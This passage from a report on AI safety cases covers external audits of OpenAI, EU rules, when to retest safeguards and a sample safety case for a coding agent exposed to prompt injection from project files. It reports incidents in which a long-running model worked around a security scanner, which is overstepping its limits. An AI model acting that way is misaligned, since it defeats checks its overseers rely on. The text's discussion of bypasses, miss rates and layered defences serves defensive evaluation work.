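METR's access to a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data still produced a useful disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

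At OpenAI, assessors face an additional restriction on publishing what employees tell them. Apollo Research can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

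NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for a bypass that others could copy, but a long one would leave customers relying on a case the developer knew was wrong.

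These first assessments will probably show little about how hard it is for customers to bypass a released model's safeguards, because OpenAI has focused them on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. A proposed second assessment by METR would cover a monitoring system and come closest to testing a single layer under attack. Internal access, however, lets assessors check claims that no test of a finished model can settle, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model inside the company.

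### What the EU code requires

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code's safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or further training. It doesn't specify what miss rate or number of hours would count as robust enough.

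OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with the code and California's law on advanced AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

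Scheduled reviews every six months are not enough on their own. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI's models went from always failing on the UK institute's hardest simulated network to always succeeding. An estimate of attackers' abilities that was accurate in July would have been badly out of date by the next scheduled review.

### What reopens the case

UK AISI described the same problem in October 2024. It named new software for building agents and newly discovered ways round safeguards as reasons to retest a model, even if its developer had not changed it. The table also includes events within a company's control.

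| Change | What may no longer be true | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model or classifier version | Every miss rate and false-alarm rate for the old version | Repeat the assembled test and the test on ordinary work |
| Wider permission | The list of routes to the harm | Trace the routes again, then try the new ones |
| New tool or data source | Which layers receive the attack and its result | Update the list of layers and repeat the assembled test |
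| Published bypass | The effort an attacker needs | Try the bypass and several variations immediately |
| Changed setting or supplier | Which layers are on and what they share | Compare the settings with the approved ones |
| Incident or near miss | Whichever assumption the event contradicted | Turn the event into a permanent test |

Some of these changes are unannounced. A supplier can substitute another model version, as happened in Yang's tests, so the company should log which version answers each request and set up an alert for when the version changes. The case also needs an expiry date because a change might still go unnoticed.

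OpenAI reconsidered its argument that its safeguards were enough after incidents with a long-running model. In one, the model worked around a scanner and openly said so in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the overall result. The incidents showed that checking each action separately was not enough, so a lower miss rate on single actions would not have fixed the argument. OpenAI therefore built tests from the incidents and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

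### Detection time and repair time

After somebody finds a bypass, the harm depends on how long it keeps working. If it causes harm at a steady rate, the expected total is:

harm = harm per day × (days to detect the bypass + days to repair it)

Suppose a published bypass leaks three of a company's credentials a day. The company takes four days to detect it and one day to repair it, so it loses 15 credentials. Halving the repair time would save one or two of them, while halving the detection time would save six. If more attackers copy the bypass each day, the later days account for more of the loss, but the company still benefits from shortening whichever delay is longer.

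Clymer and colleagues allow the developer one month to correct a deployment after detecting a growing risk. They simulated a sudden complete bypass and found that the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. That leaves the developer about two months to detect the problem. These figures come from example parameters and apply only to slow harms.

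A quick fix may block only the published wording of a bypass. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each new one and giving them to different testers, which shows how well the update works against attackers who change a few details. The developer should also rerun the false-alarm test, since a rushed update can block ordinary requests.

Developers may also publish only one part of the response time. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI also stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This removes the human decision but still depends on detection.

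### A one-page case for the coding agent

The following invented case is for the company whose developers use a coding agent. The company has moved the agent's settings into central management and limited uploads to its own projects. The evidence from the company's checks is hypothetical, but the vendor's figures come from Anthropic.

> The decision is that developers may use the agent until 7 March 2027 on projects whose credentials open only test systems. The claim is that text an outsider plants in a project file will not lead the agent to leak a credential that opens customer data, and that leaks of test credentials will do little harm. The claim does not cover dishonest employees, malicious extensions, or harmful code that the agent might add to the product.

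| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach any credential that opens customer data | Search of every laptop and project | Inspected |
| Test systems hold no customer data and cannot connect to live systems | Review of data and network rules, plus connection attempts | Inspected and tested |
| A leaked test credential stops working within an hour | Attempts to use expired credentials | Tested |
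| Monitoring detects a leaked credential | None | **Not measured** |
| Staff cancel a credential within 15 minutes of an alert | Two drills | Tested |
| The model seldom follows planted instructions | Vendor's 0.09% success rate for attacks tuned to an older model | **Not measured for attacks tuned to this model** |
| The sandbox blocks uploads outside the company's projects | Attempts at 50 other destinations | Tested for those destinations; **not measured for unknown routes** |
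| The action classifier catches uploads that the sandbox permits | Vendor's 5.7% miss rate on synthetic attempts | **Not measured on the company's work** |
| The model, sandbox and classifier seldom fail together | None | **Not measured** |
| Developers cannot switch off the sandbox or classifier | Attempts from an ordinary developer account | Tested |

> This argument should be reopened if the model, a tool, a permission or a central setting changes, if somebody publishes a relevant bypass, if a credential leaks, or if the agent reaches the last layer preventing a leak.

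The case justifies the decision even though half of its steps include something nobody has measured. If the model, sandbox, classifier and monitoring all failed at once, an outsider would get up to an hour's access to a system without customer data. The company can check the steps that limit the damage even if it doesn't know how often attacks succeed. But it has to repeat the search for live credentials regularly, because a developer could add one to a project at any time.

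The same evidence would not justify using the agent on projects with live credentials, because the company would then depend on leaks being rare, which it has not measured. Multiplying the vendor's 0.09% by the classifier's 5.7% would not show that only one attack in about 20,000 gets through. Those figures come from different tests with different attacks, and neither test used attackers who had adapted to the company's system. Before extending the agent's access, the company would need to test all the layers together, with skilled attackers trying to extract a dummy credential from its own set-up.
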